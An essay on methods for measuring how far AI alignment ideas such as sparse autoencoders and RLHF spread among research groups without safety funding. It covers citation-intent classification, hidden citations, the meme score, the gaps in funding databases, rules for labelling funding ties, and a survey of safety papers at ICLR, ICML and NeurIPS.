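Researchers often cite a paper without using anything from it. *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* (Nishikawa and Koshiba, 2024) examined 181 citations from papers on renewable energy and climate change. Human coders had labeled 128 of them as background and only 9 as use. The share of use is probably higher in machine learning, where researchers often run each other's code, but someone still has to sort the papers a search returns by what each one does with the idea.

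### A scale of use

Four steps are enough for this. The table applies them to sparse autoencoders, with invented example sentences.

| Step | What the authors do | Example sentence | Uptake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Name the idea or cite its origin | "Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to interpret language models." | No |
| Uses | Apply the idea in their own work | "We trained a sparse autoencoder on a protein model and inspected its features." | Yes |
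| Extends | Change the idea or build something new from it | "We modify the sparse autoencoder so that it learns features shared by two models." | Yes |
| Tests or disputes | Check whether the idea works, or argue in detail that it doesn't | "The features predicted the model's errors no better than a simple linear classifier did." | Yes |

A paper can both extend and test a method, so it is best to record every step that applies and count the paper once.

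Some cases need a rule. Machine learning papers often include a baseline, an existing method that the new one is meant to beat. Running the baseline counts as use, but copying its scores from another paper is only a mention. A group that studies a commercial chatbot hasn't used RLHF, because the company did the training. Downloading and running someone else's trained sparse autoencoder counts as use, although it takes much less effort than training one. To record that difference, the coder can also note whether the paper's main result depends on the idea.

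A critical test counts as uptake because the group spent its own time checking whether the idea works, which researchers rarely do for an idea they consider irrelevant. A sentence of doubt in a literature review is only a mention. Leaving out critical tests would also remove some of the best evidence, independent tests like those Danchev and colleagues studied. Favorable and unfavorable tests should appear separately in the results, because if most new papers on an idea refute it, the idea is getting attention without proving useful.

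### Classifying citations automatically

Researchers have long tried to automate this sorting with programs that classify a citation's purpose from the sentence that contains it, and sometimes from the surrounding sentences. Two collections of hand-labeled citations are standard tests for these programs. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 citations from language-processing papers in six classes: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. SciCite has about 11,000 citations from several sciences in three classes: background, method, and comparison of results. Neither collection matches the scale exactly. SciCite's method class doesn't separate using an idea from extending it, and neither collection has a separate class for testing an idea, because their comparison classes also include ordinary baselines.

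The usual measure of accuracy is macro-F1. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. A precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, for example, give an F1 of 62%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class such as extension affects it as much as background does, and a macro-F1 of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the labels are right.

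Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, prompted twelve open language models with instructions and up to ten examples per class. The best model's top scores were about 65% on ACL-ARC and 80% on SciCite, although Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, quote 63.7% and 78.3% for the same experiments. Fine-tuning the best model on labeled citations raised its scores to 68.5% and 86.8%.

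Newer results are similar. Bezerra and Amancio tested eight open models and reached 61.7% and 75.8% by prompting. Fine-tuning a much smaller network gave them 70.1% and 85.2%. The highest published scores in their comparison are 76.2% and 89.6%, from CiteFusion, which combines several networks.

For a count of uptake, the kind of error matters more than the average score, and the most common errors mislabel use as background. One of the best models in the same tests labeled 30% of SciCite's method citations as background (427 of 1,407). On ACL-ARC, it labeled 43 of 80 comparisons as background and recognized extensions in only 5 of 16 attempts. The last figure is very uncertain because the 16 attempts cover only four citations, each classified four times.

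These models are small enough to run on a single graphics card or a desktop computer, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to sort citations into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning. The model agreed moderately with the majority of three human readers (Cohen's kappa of 0.60).

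Any model needs the citing sentence. When Bezerra and Amancio gave a model the abstracts of the citing and cited papers instead, its macro-F1 on ACL-ARC fell to between 20% and 26%. Defining each class in the prompt raised scores on SciCite by 9.5 percentage points for one model and 2.8 for another.

### What the errors do to a small count

Suppose that 300 papers cite a founding work and 60 of them use its idea. A classifier finds 70% of those 60, roughly as in the SciCite test, and wrongly labels 8% of the other 240 as using the idea (an invented rate). Its list then has 61 papers, 42 of them correct and 19 wrong. The total is only one more than the true count, but nearly a third of the listed papers don't use the idea, and 18 papers that do are missing.

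Now suppose only 15 of the 300 papers use the idea. The same classifier finds about 10 of them and adds 23 false ones, so it reports 33, more than twice the true number. If use grew fourfold, from 15 papers in one year to 60 in another, the classifier's count would rise from 33 to 61, which is less than double.

Misclassification is more likely when a paper cites the same work several times. The classifier labels each sentence separately, and a paper counts as a user if any one of its citations is labeled as use. If the classifier wrongly labels 8% of background sentences as use, and its errors are independent, a paper with five background citations has a 34% chance of at least one false label. Long papers with thorough reviews of earlier work would therefore wrongly be counted as users most often.

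A hand-coded sample can correct the total, but it can't identify every paper with a wrong label. Those labels matter because the next step is to look up who funded each group. For a few hundred papers, it is therefore better to read them all, which takes 50 hours for 300 papers at ten minutes each. Two people should independently code at least a shared sample and report how often they agree. A language model can still save time by finding every passage that names the idea. Nishikawa and Koshiba, who tested the older GPT-3.5, also suggest using a model as an additional coder when there are too few people, or as a reference when human coders disagree. With several thousand papers, a classifier becomes worthwhile, if only to remove obvious passing mentions before people read the rest.

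Human readers are most needed for spotting criticism, because researchers often express it indirectly and a model can miss it even when its labels are consistent. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave GPT-5 a footnote from 1975 that credits one scholar with introducing a distinction, which two others then "reiterated". GPT-5 labeled the citation as supplementary in all 30 runs. But G. N. Gilbert, one of the two, had pointed out in 1977 that the wording could be an implied rebuke for failing to give credit. When Simons supplied the full texts and asked for other interpretations, GPT-5 picked out the same wording but more often read it as a remark about the idea's history. Its interpretations also changed with the examples in the prompt.

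Citing sentences may also become less informative as researchers use language models to write them. Liu and colleagues removed the citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 and had six models fill the gaps. The human authors had written contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. In nearly every model's version, at least half of the humans' contrasting citations lost their critical tone. The models also cited the paper's own authors or their direct collaborators less often, in 0.5% to 1.6% of citations compared with 7% to 10% of the human ones.

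If researchers keep sentences that mention founding works only in passing, those works will collect more citations from people outside the field, and disagreement will be harder to find. A coder should therefore look for uptake in a paper's methods and results, where researchers report what they did.

### Use without a citation

Reading the papers that cite a founding work still won't reveal groups that use the idea without citing it. This happens most often with famous ideas, through a process called obliteration by incorporation, first described by the sociologist Robert Merton. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* gives the example of the "Keeling curve", a name that authors can use without citing Charles David Keeling's papers on carbon dioxide.

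Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers name a topic without citing its founding work. They used the full text of about a million papers to find catchphrases that point almost exclusively to one topic, and matched each topic with its founding papers. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper contained the catchphrase but cited none of the founding papers. Across 343 topics in physics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The chance that a paper naming a topic also cited its founding work fell by about 20% over 20 years.

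The more papers mentioned a topic, the smaller the share that cited its origin (a correlation of −0.61). The number of ordinary citations had almost no relation to hidden citations. Computer science showed the same pattern, even for a topic as new as deep reinforcement learning. An alignment method could therefore start to lose citations within a few years if it spreads quickly.

Papers can also mention a tool without citing it. According to *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies*, 41% of the 10,123 articles that mention the UK Biobank, a large medical database, cite none of the papers that introduced it. The same could easily happen to a public package for training sparse autoencoders.

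A full-text search can recover much of this use. The searcher looks for the idea's name, removes the papers the citation search already found, and grades the rest on the same scale, since a hidden citation may also be a passing mention. The name has to be specific, so "RLHF" would work, but "alignment" has too many meanings. It also has to be the name other researchers use, which may not come from the founding paper. Meng and colleagues found that 79% of founding papers didn't contain their own catchphrase in the title or abstract. The main founding paper for RLHF, for example, has "human preferences" in its title where later authors write "human feedback".

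Text search can't replace citation search, because some papers cite the paper behind a tool or database without naming the tool or database in their text. Adding the most popular reviews and textbooks to the citation search would also find many users who don't cite a founding paper. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a review or other work that itself cited a founding paper.

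### The meme score

Counting the papers that contain a term doesn't show whether it spreads from paper to paper. *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes* (Kuhn, Perc and Helbing, 2014) introduces a score to measure this spread. The paper applies "meme", Richard Dawkins's word for a piece of culture that spreads by copying, to words and phrases in research papers. It treats a phrase as inherited when a paper repeats it from a paper it cites.

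Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has 100,000 papers. Of these, 400 cite at least one paper whose title or abstract contains a certain term, and 120 of the 400 contain the term themselves. The other 99,600 cite no such paper, but 60 of them contain the term anyway. The score then has these parts:

| Part | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking factor | Among papers that cite a paper with the term, the share that contain it | 120 ÷ 400 = 0.30 |
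| Sparking factor | Among papers that cite no paper with the term, the share that contain it | 60 ÷ 99,600 = 0.0006 |
| Propagation score | Sticking factor ÷ sparking factor | about 500 |
| Frequency | Share of all papers that contain the term | 180 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0018 |
| Meme score | Frequency × propagation score | about 0.90 |

A paper is about 500 times as likely to contain the term if it cites a paper that does. A word such as "method" scores low because authors use it regardless of what they cite. Multiplying by frequency keeps rare phrases from dominating the ranking.

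Very rare terms can still get extreme scores by chance. To prevent this, Kuhn and colleagues add a small number, usually 3, to both denominators and to the numerator of the sparking factor. In the example, this lowers the propagation score by only about 5%, from 498 to 471. For a term that appears in 2 of 4 citing papers and in 1 of the other 99,996 papers, it lowers the score from about 50,000 to 7,100.

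The score picks out meaningful terms surprisingly well for a method that uses no dictionary. Two doctoral students with physics degrees judged the 150 highest-scoring phrases from a large physics collection, and agreed that 81% were important concepts in physics, compared with 25% of randomly chosen phrases. When Kuhn and colleagues shuffled the texts among papers from about the same time, leaving the citation network unchanged, the number of phrases with a score above zero fell from about 1.4 million to 89,000. The scores therefore depend on the citations between papers, not just on which terms were popular at the time.

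The score has two weaknesses as a measure of uptake. It treats each spelling or synonym as a separate term. It can also fall as a method becomes routine, because more authors then use the term without citing any paper that contains it. If the 60 such papers in the example became 600 and nothing else changed, four times as many papers would contain the term, but the meme score would drop from 0.90 to 0.36. Because a falling score may reflect wider use, reporting the sticking and sparking factors separately is safer.

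### Who passes a term on, and who picks it up

Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, adapted the sticking factor to compare companies with universities. They calculated what share of the papers citing at least one paper with both the term and a given kind of affiliation contain the term themselves. *Big Missing Data* (2017) had earlier compared the spread of terms by the gender of the cited authors. Giziński and colleagues did not adapt the sparking factor. A version for one kind of affiliation would count a term as arising independently even if the authors had seen it in a cited paper with another affiliation.

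They applied this measure to 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020. Almost 98% had only academic affiliations, a category that also included government laboratories and other research institutes. About 0.5% came only from the 17 large technology companies they called Big Tech.

Giziński and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the sticking factors for academia, companies and Big Tech. But when they compared the same terms across groups, terms stuck most often when the cited paper came from Big Tech, followed by companies in general, and least often when it came from academia. They concluded that it is too simple to say Big Tech dominates AI research. Their results don't show why company papers pass terms on more effectively, though fame and computing resources are possible reasons. A paper that cites both a company and a university for the same term counts toward both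 groups.

The same calculation works for funding ties if we replace "Big Tech" with "groups tied to a safety funder". That would show how well tied groups pass an idea on, but measuring uptake also requires knowing who picks it up, so we have to split the citing papers by funding ties too. The most useful figure comes from papers by untied groups that cite a tied group's paper containing the term. It is the share of those citing papers that also contain the term.

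Suppose that, in the example, tied groups wrote all the cited papers that contain the term. Of the 400 papers that cite them, 250 come from tied groups, and 90 of these contain the term (36%). The other 150 come from untied groups, and 30 of these contain it (20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 27%). The citing papers from untied groups contain the term less often than those from tied groups, but still more than 300 times as often as papers that cite no work containing it.

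A further calculation, limited to untied papers whose cited sources for the term are also all untied, can show whether the idea still depends on funded groups. If these papers repeat the term as often as those that cite tied groups, the idea is spreading among untied groups without new papers from funded ones. The samples will usually be small at first. If 14 of 40 such papers contained the term, the share would be 35%, with an interval from 22% to 50%, which is too wide for a firm comparison.

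A term in an abstract is still only a rough sign of use. For example, the sentence "Unlike RLHF, our method needs no human labels" could appear in the abstract of a paper that didn't use RLHF. These shares are therefore most useful for large collections that nobody can read in full, and for choosing which papers to grade by hand. They also depend on labeling each group correctly as tied or untied.

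## Deciding which authors have safety funding ties

The number of groups found to have no safety funding ties depends on which records someone searches and which links they count as ties. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) faced both choices in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, where they traced money from 14 large technology companies, rather than safety funders, to computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched websites and published CVs for 267 professors and recorded yes, no or unknown for each of three links: a grant or award from one of the companies, company money during the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral years, and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting.

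Among professors with a yes or no answer, 52% (77 of 149) had received a grant or award. When Abdalla and Abdalla counted any of the three links, the share rose to 84% (125 of 148). Both figures leave out the unknowns, who made up more than 40% of the professors. If none of the unknowns had a link, the share with any link would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Treating every unknown as a no would have classified 142 professors as having no link to the companies, but the records supported that conclusion for only 23.

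### Labels and time limits

Each group gets one of three labels for its ties to safety funding: direct tie, indirect tie or none found. "None found" should mean that someone checked records that could have shown a tie. If a group's papers have no acknowledgments and its leader has no CV online, it is better to set the group aside as "records missing" and report the count with and without such groups.

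| Finding | Label | Period to search |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from a safety funder to the group or its leader | Direct | Three years before the paper first appeared |
| Fellowship or salary from a safety funder for an author in the group | Direct | The same three years |
| Government grant that a safety funder helped to pay for | Indirect | The same three years |
| Computing time donated for safety research | Indirect | The same three years |
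| Co-author from another group whom a safety funder pays | Indirect | This paper and the group's earlier papers on the idea |
| Older grant, fellowship or post paid for by a safety funder | Indirect | Whole career of the group leader and first author |
| Nothing in any of these records | None found | All of the above |

A paper and a group that wrote it can have different labels. If a group with a safety grant writes a paper with a group that has none, the paper has a direct tie because a safety funder pays one of its authors, but the second group has only an indirect tie, through the first. We are counting groups, so we label the second group as indirect.

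Disclosure rules are a reasonable guide to how far back to look. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) used the periods that leading journals set for competing interests: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also uses three years. These periods are long enough for most direct ties, but a fellowship can influence what someone works on for much longer, so the table covers the whole careers of the group leader and first author. The longer search adds little work, because few researchers had safety funding before the mid-2010s.

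A grant counts if it was running at any time in the three years, even if the funder awarded it earlier. A four-year grant from early 2023 still pays for research in late 2026, but a search limited to awards from the previous three years would miss it.

### The paper's acknowledgments

The first check is to search the whole paper for the names of safety funders, because authors don't always list their funding in a section called "Acknowledgments". *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) points out that this information can also appear in a separate funding section, at the start of the paper or in small print without a heading.

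NeurIPS papers should be among the easier to check. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors with accepted papers to list all outside support for the work over the previous 36 months, including computing. They must also disclose other financial relationships that people could see as influencing the paper. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* reported in 2020 that the conference was requiring financial disclosure for the first time. That year's rule already covered 36 months and donated computing.

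This rule still misses some funding ties. Authors don't have to disclose their primary affiliation as a competing interest, so a salary from a safety nonprofit may appear only as an affiliation under the title. They also decide whether a grant for another project is relevant. They don't have to disclose support that ended more than 36 months earlier, and NeurIPS had no such requirement before 2020.

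Preprints are harder to check, partly because many conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers, so authors leave out acknowledgments that could identify them. ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, told authors in its 2023 *Funding Sources Disclosure* policy to include acknowledgments only in the final version. NeurIPS authors also add their funding after acceptance. If authors post the submitted version online and never update it, the preprint will name no funder. A coder should look for the final version, and treat a preprint without acknowledgments as missing funding data.

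### How complete the databases are

Reading acknowledgments is practical for a few hundred papers. For larger collections, researchers usually rely on databases that have already extracted the funders' names, but these databases miss many funders.

Grassano and colleagues checked two databases against 7,510 UK cancer papers from 2011, whose acknowledgments they had coded by hand. Web of Science, a commercial citation database, had funding data for about 93% of the papers that acknowledged a funder. MEDLINE, a database of medical research, had it for less than half. Even where a database had funding data, the list of funders was wrong or incomplete in about 32% of cases for Web of Science and about 75% for MEDLINE.

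A newer comparison counted individual funders. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, matched the names in Web of Science to a standard list of organizations, then compared the results with the acknowledgments in 250 papers. They did the same for two other databases, OpenAlex and Dimensions, with 100 papers each:

| Database | Funders found (recall) | Listed funders that were correct (precision) | Papers with every funder found |
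|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 48% |

The 93% from the cancer papers and the 73% here are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a paper acknowledges funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, but the database lists only NSF. That entry counts as a success when measuring whether a paper has any funding data, but it fails for our purpose because it omits the funder we are looking for. All three databases listed at least one correct funder for at least 95% of the papers, so an entry can look complete when a safety funder is missing.

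Small funders are the most likely to be missed when funder names are standardized. Dalsgaard and colleagues matched nearly all names that occurred at least 1,000 times in Web of Science, but failed to match 21% of names with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, 58% of those with 10 to 100, and 74% of the rarest. Many safety funders probably fall into these less frequent groups. The unmatched names remain in the data, so searching the original text is safer than searching the standardized names. Dimensions has a more basic problem, because the version they examined had fewer than 700 different funders. OpenAlex may have improved since their September 2025 snapshot, because it planned to start extracting funders from papers' full text in 2026.

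No database can identify a funder that a paper's authors never mentioned. Grassano and colleagues list earlier studies that started with grants and then looked at the resulting papers. Researchers funded by Australia's medical research council acknowledged it in 75% of their papers, while only 53% of the papers from Dutch climate programs had any funding information. If the same rates applied to safety grants, and a database recorded 73% of the acknowledged funders, it would identify the grant for only 39% to 55% of the papers that had one.

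Machine learning papers are at a further disadvantage because funding databases developed around journals. Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas examined the three Web of Science journal indexes in *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (2016). Articles and reviews made up more than 99% of the documents with funding text, but only 73% of all documents. Funding coverage was too low to use before 2009, and almost nonexistent for papers in German, French or Spanish.

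Crossref, an open registry of publication records, depends on publishers to submit funding data. Mugabushaka, van Eck and Waltman (2022), in *Funding Covid-19 research*, found such data for only 17% of the Covid-19 publications they could look up there. They could not look up about half of the publications from 2020 and 2021 because these had no DOI, the permanent identifier Crossref uses. Some of the publications without funding data may have had no funding, because many researchers began work on the pandemic before they could apply for a grant.

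The same uncertainty applies to machine learning. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, took funding data from Scopus, another commercial database, for papers at ten leading AI conferences. They found no funder for 53% of the papers at the two machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, between 2018 and 2022. The share was 36% for language processing and 27% for the two general AI conferences. A missing funder could mean that the authors had no outside money, that they did the research as part of a company job, that they forgot to acknowledge a grant, or that Scopus didn't record it. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of how many papers lacked funding. They also had to leave out NeurIPS because their version of Scopus didn't cover it.

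### Matching the names of funders

The same funder can appear under many names, so a search needs a way to group them. Gnewuch and Ruas started with 78,333 funder names from the conference papers and the papers connected to them by citations. One person reviewed the 4,206 most frequent names, which were 5% of the total but accounted for 74% of all mentions, and identified 382 company names. They reduced these to 216 by merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research". A program then compared the remaining funder names with these 216 and accepted those with at least 90% similarity, which added 2,754 names for a total of 3,136 corporate names.

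Grouping funder names by spelling works fairly well for companies because most variants contain the company's name, as "Google Cloud" does. It works badly for safety funders. "Coefficient Giving", "Good Ventures" and "Open Philanthropy" can all refer to the same source of money, but their spellings are too different for a program to match.

A program that matches funders by the similarity of their names can make mistakes. One common measure of similarity doubles the number of characters that two names share in the same order and divides the result by their combined length. By this measure, "Open Philanthropy" and its older form "Open Philanthropy Project" are 81% similar. So are "Future of Life Institute", a safety funder, and "Future of Humanity Institute", a former research center at Oxford. Only the first pair is a match, but a threshold of 90% would reject both pairs and one of 80% would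 accept both.

There are few enough safety funders to list their current names, former names and abbreviations by hand. Someone then has to read each match in context, especially for abbreviations. "SFF", for example, can mean the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Norway's program of state-funded centers of excellence. A language model can help find candidates, but its decisions need checking. When Dalsgaard and colleagues used language models to judge matches, the models tended to confuse organizations or give wrong answers confidently.

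### Funders' grant lists

The second check is to compare the names in funders' published grant lists with those of the paper's authors and their group's leader. A grant to the leader matters even if it was for another project, because it may have paid for students, equipment or time that the group also used for this paper.

Grant lists often name a university or research center instead of a person. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, doesn't identify every Berkeley researcher who benefited. The coder has to find out who belonged to the center at the time, perhaps from archived copies of its website. Common personal names can produce false matches, so the institution and field should match too. Trace, Manifund's grants database, can speed up the search.

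Some money passes through another organization before it reaches a research group. The clearest example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) program that Open Philanthropy partly funded. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, describes the program as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of that budget. NSF later announced a first round of $10.9 million for 11 projects, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

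A grant from this program is an indirect tie because NSF managed the review and chose the winners, although staff of the two philanthropies could observe the review and read the proposals. The tie still matters for measuring uptake because the call covered work on interpreting the internal logic of trained models and listed competently achieving unintended objectives as an unsafe behavior. A winning group that then used sparse autoencoders or studied specification gaming may have received the grant to do that work.

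Matching authors to Open Philanthropy's grant list would miss these groups, because the list names NSF as the recipient. The coder has to search NSF's awards for titles that begin with "SLES", the prefix NSF asked applicants to use. NSF also required the winners to acknowledge its partners in their publications. If a paper gives only a grant number, the award record may show the partnership. One such record, reposted by the grants site GrantEngine, names Open Philanthropy as NSF's partner in the abstract of a project that tests its methods on small autonomous cars.

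Other government programs also have private partners, so the partners need to be checked. The National AI Research Institutes are an NSF-led program whose partners include the Simons Foundation, the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel, according to a notice from the University of Southern California. None of the three is primarily known for funding AI safety, so a grant from this program is not a tie unless another document shows that it includes safety money. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a similar $20 million program on fairness in AI that Amazon and NSF funded. A grant from that program is a tie to a company but not to a safety funder.

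The UK's Alignment Project is different because its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds AI safety research. A grant from the project is therefore an indirect tie. A grant funded entirely by the AI Security Institute is not a tie by our definition, because the institute is part of the government. But it would be misleading to say that a group with such a grant took up alignment without being paid to.

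A general research award from Google is not safety funding, but a company grant specifically for alignment research raises the same problem. The simplest solution is to record "other safety money" in a separate column and report how many untied groups have it. The coder should classify each grant by its call or description, since the company's name doesn't show what the money was for.

### Fellowships and funded students

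A fellowship from a safety funder is a direct tie while it pays an author, and an indirect tie if it ended more than three years before the paper appeared. Acknowledgments can omit fellowships, so the author's CV and any list of fellows the funder has published are better sources.

The hardest case is a group whose only safety funding goes to a single student. Suppose a professor has only government grants, but one of the group's six students holds a safety fellowship and is first author of its first paper on sparse autoencoders. The group has a direct tie for this idea, because the fellowship probably influenced the choice of topic. The professor's decision to supervise the work is some evidence of outside interest, but weaker than if the group had started it without the student.

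Suppose another student in the same group had used sparse autoencoders a year earlier, before the funded student arrived. The fellowship can't explain that first use, so the coder should label the group by the ties it had when it adopted the idea and record the later fellowship separately. If instead the funded student used them first and then left, and the rest of the group kept using them, that would suggest the idea had gained support beyond the fellowship.

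The number of groups with a direct tie only through a student is worth reporting. If there are many, excluding them all could hide real interest among professors who have no safety grants themselves.

### Donated computing

Experiments on large models need expensive hardware, so free computing time can matter as much as a grant. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, lends researchers a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists users who include professors at more than a dozen universities, such as Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and KAIST in Korea. A search that covered only grants could make many of them appear to have no safety funding ties.

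Using the CAIS cluster is an indirect tie, because CAIS provides it for work on machine learning safety. An earlier application form was "primarily for professors", though others could apply. CAIS later limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. Those researchers already have a direct tie through their grants, so the computing tie matters most for earlier users.

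CAIS publishes a list of papers that used the cluster, which makes this tie easier to trace than most gifts of computing time. The list includes work on detecting Android malware and finding security flaws in source code, so the coder shouldn't check only papers that look like alignment research. If a group appears on the list for one paper, the coder should also mark its other papers from the same period, because access to the cluster may have freed the group's own machines for other work.

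Ordinary hardware gifts do not count as safety funding ties. A group that thanks NVIDIA for a graphics card may have received it through a general academic program. As with company grants, the purpose of the donation matters.

### Co-authors and their employers

Looking up co-authors from other institutions is slow, but they often connect a group to safety funding. Their affiliations are a good place to start. If a co-author works for a safety nonprofit, the next step is to check whether a safety funder supports it, since the co-author's salary then comes at least partly from safety money. A co-author at a university needs the same grant and fellowship checks as the group's own members.

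If one author with a tie is enough to count a paper as tied, the share of tied papers can be much larger than the share of tied authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted an author as tied if, within the journal's disclosure period, the author had taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees. They found that 21% of authors had a tie, but 49% of papers had at least one tied author. Similarly, if 5% of authors in a field had safety funding and were spread at random across papers, 23% of papers with five authors would include at least one funded author.

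Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie in their data. If we counted every past co-author with safety funding, few active groups might be left without a tie, and the label would be of little use. The table therefore limits the search to the paper itself and the group's earlier papers on the same idea. A group has a relevant tie if it learned about sparse autoencoders from a funded co-author, but not if it only wrote an unrelated paper with that person six years ago.

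### Earlier posts

People also carry ideas between jobs. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied how five topics reached computer science departments in the US and Canada, using the hiring records of 2,583 professors and the titles of about 200,000 of their publications. They counted a topic as arriving through hiring if the first person in a department to publish on it was a new professor with earlier work on the topic. Because publication takes time, they counted work published up to two years after the move as earlier work too.

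Of 241 cases in which a topic reached a department, 88 (37%) came through hiring. Some of these will be coincidences, in which a new professor happened to be the first in the department to publish on the topic. To estimate how many, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the paper titles at random and repeated the count. Hiring still appeared to account for 20% to 34% of adoptions, depending on the topic. The real figures were significantly higher for four of the five topics, most clearly for mechanism design (48%, against an expected 21%). For deep learning they were almost the same (35% and 34%), possibly because it was so popular that many existing professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it.

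A department can gain a user of alignment ideas by hiring one, without anyone already there changing their mind. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher spends two years studying sparse autoencoders on a safety grant, then becomes a professor elsewhere and continues the work with only government money. Three years later, a search of current funding would find no safety funding tie for the new group, while a search of the professor's whole career would find an indirect one.

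If a professor worked on an idea in a safety-funded post, their continued use of it after the post ended is weaker evidence for the idea than adoption by an outsider. A column for how the idea reached the group lets readers separate the two cases. It can record whether the group's leader or the paper's first author had already worked on the idea in a safety-funded post, and when that post ended. CVs and doctoral theses usually contain enough information to fill it in.

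### What the search can still miss

A search of public records can miss most of a researcher's funding. In the social media study, only 20% of the papers contained evidence of a link to industry, but a wider search found ties for 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could check the wider search against the CVs of academics who had edited some of the papers. Funding statements in papers and companies' published lists of awards revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor (95% interval 5% to 25%).

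A search for safety funding might do better, because many safety funders publish their grants, while companies often give money without announcing it. The 14% also refers to years of funding, not people, and a researcher with ten years of support needs only one visible year within the search period to count as tied. In the social media study, the most connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration, so many of the missed years probably belonged to people who already had a known tie.

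Researchers with one small grant are much easier to miss, and may be more common among groups that seem untied. It is therefore worth reading the group leader's CV before labelling any group "none found", even if the automated checks have turned up nothing. The published results should include the funder names searched, the grant lists and their dates, and the number of groups for which the coder found a CV.

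## What the largest counts have found

No large published count measures how many academic groups without safety funding use a particular alignment idea. The 2026 survey of 55,794 conference papers comes closest because it also looked for the organizations and funders behind the safety papers it found.

### Safety papers at three conferences

The conference survey covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes: safety (risks from frontier models and misaligned systems); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. The compilers published its reasoning for each of these papers, so anyone can check the decisions.

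| Conference year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold, so the growth of machine learning as a whole can't explain the increase. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Commercial interest in chatbots probably accounts for part of that jump, because papers from 2024 were among the first that researchers could start after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

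To find out who was behind each safety paper, the compilers searched its opening pages and acknowledgments for names on a list, and a language model checked each match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could retrieve had a verified match.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804 and accounted for 85% of the total increase. The compilers concluded that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations and their funders.

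Nine papers are too few to measure how far the linked share has fallen, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 9 runs from 27% to 81%. The totals allow a better comparison. If about 600 papers have a link and 150 of those are from 2026, then about 450 of the 1,329 earlier papers have one, or roughly a third. The share for 2026 is 16%, so it seems to have halved. Part of this fall may be because the 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which requires authors to list their funding and so probably has the easiest papers to link.

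### What a link means

Many of the links are to companies. Google DeepMind is listed as an affiliation on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These three account for at most 232 of the 600 linked papers, and fewer if some papers have authors from more than one of them. A company salary is not a tie to a safety funder, so the number of linked papers doesn't measure how much research safety philanthropy paid for.

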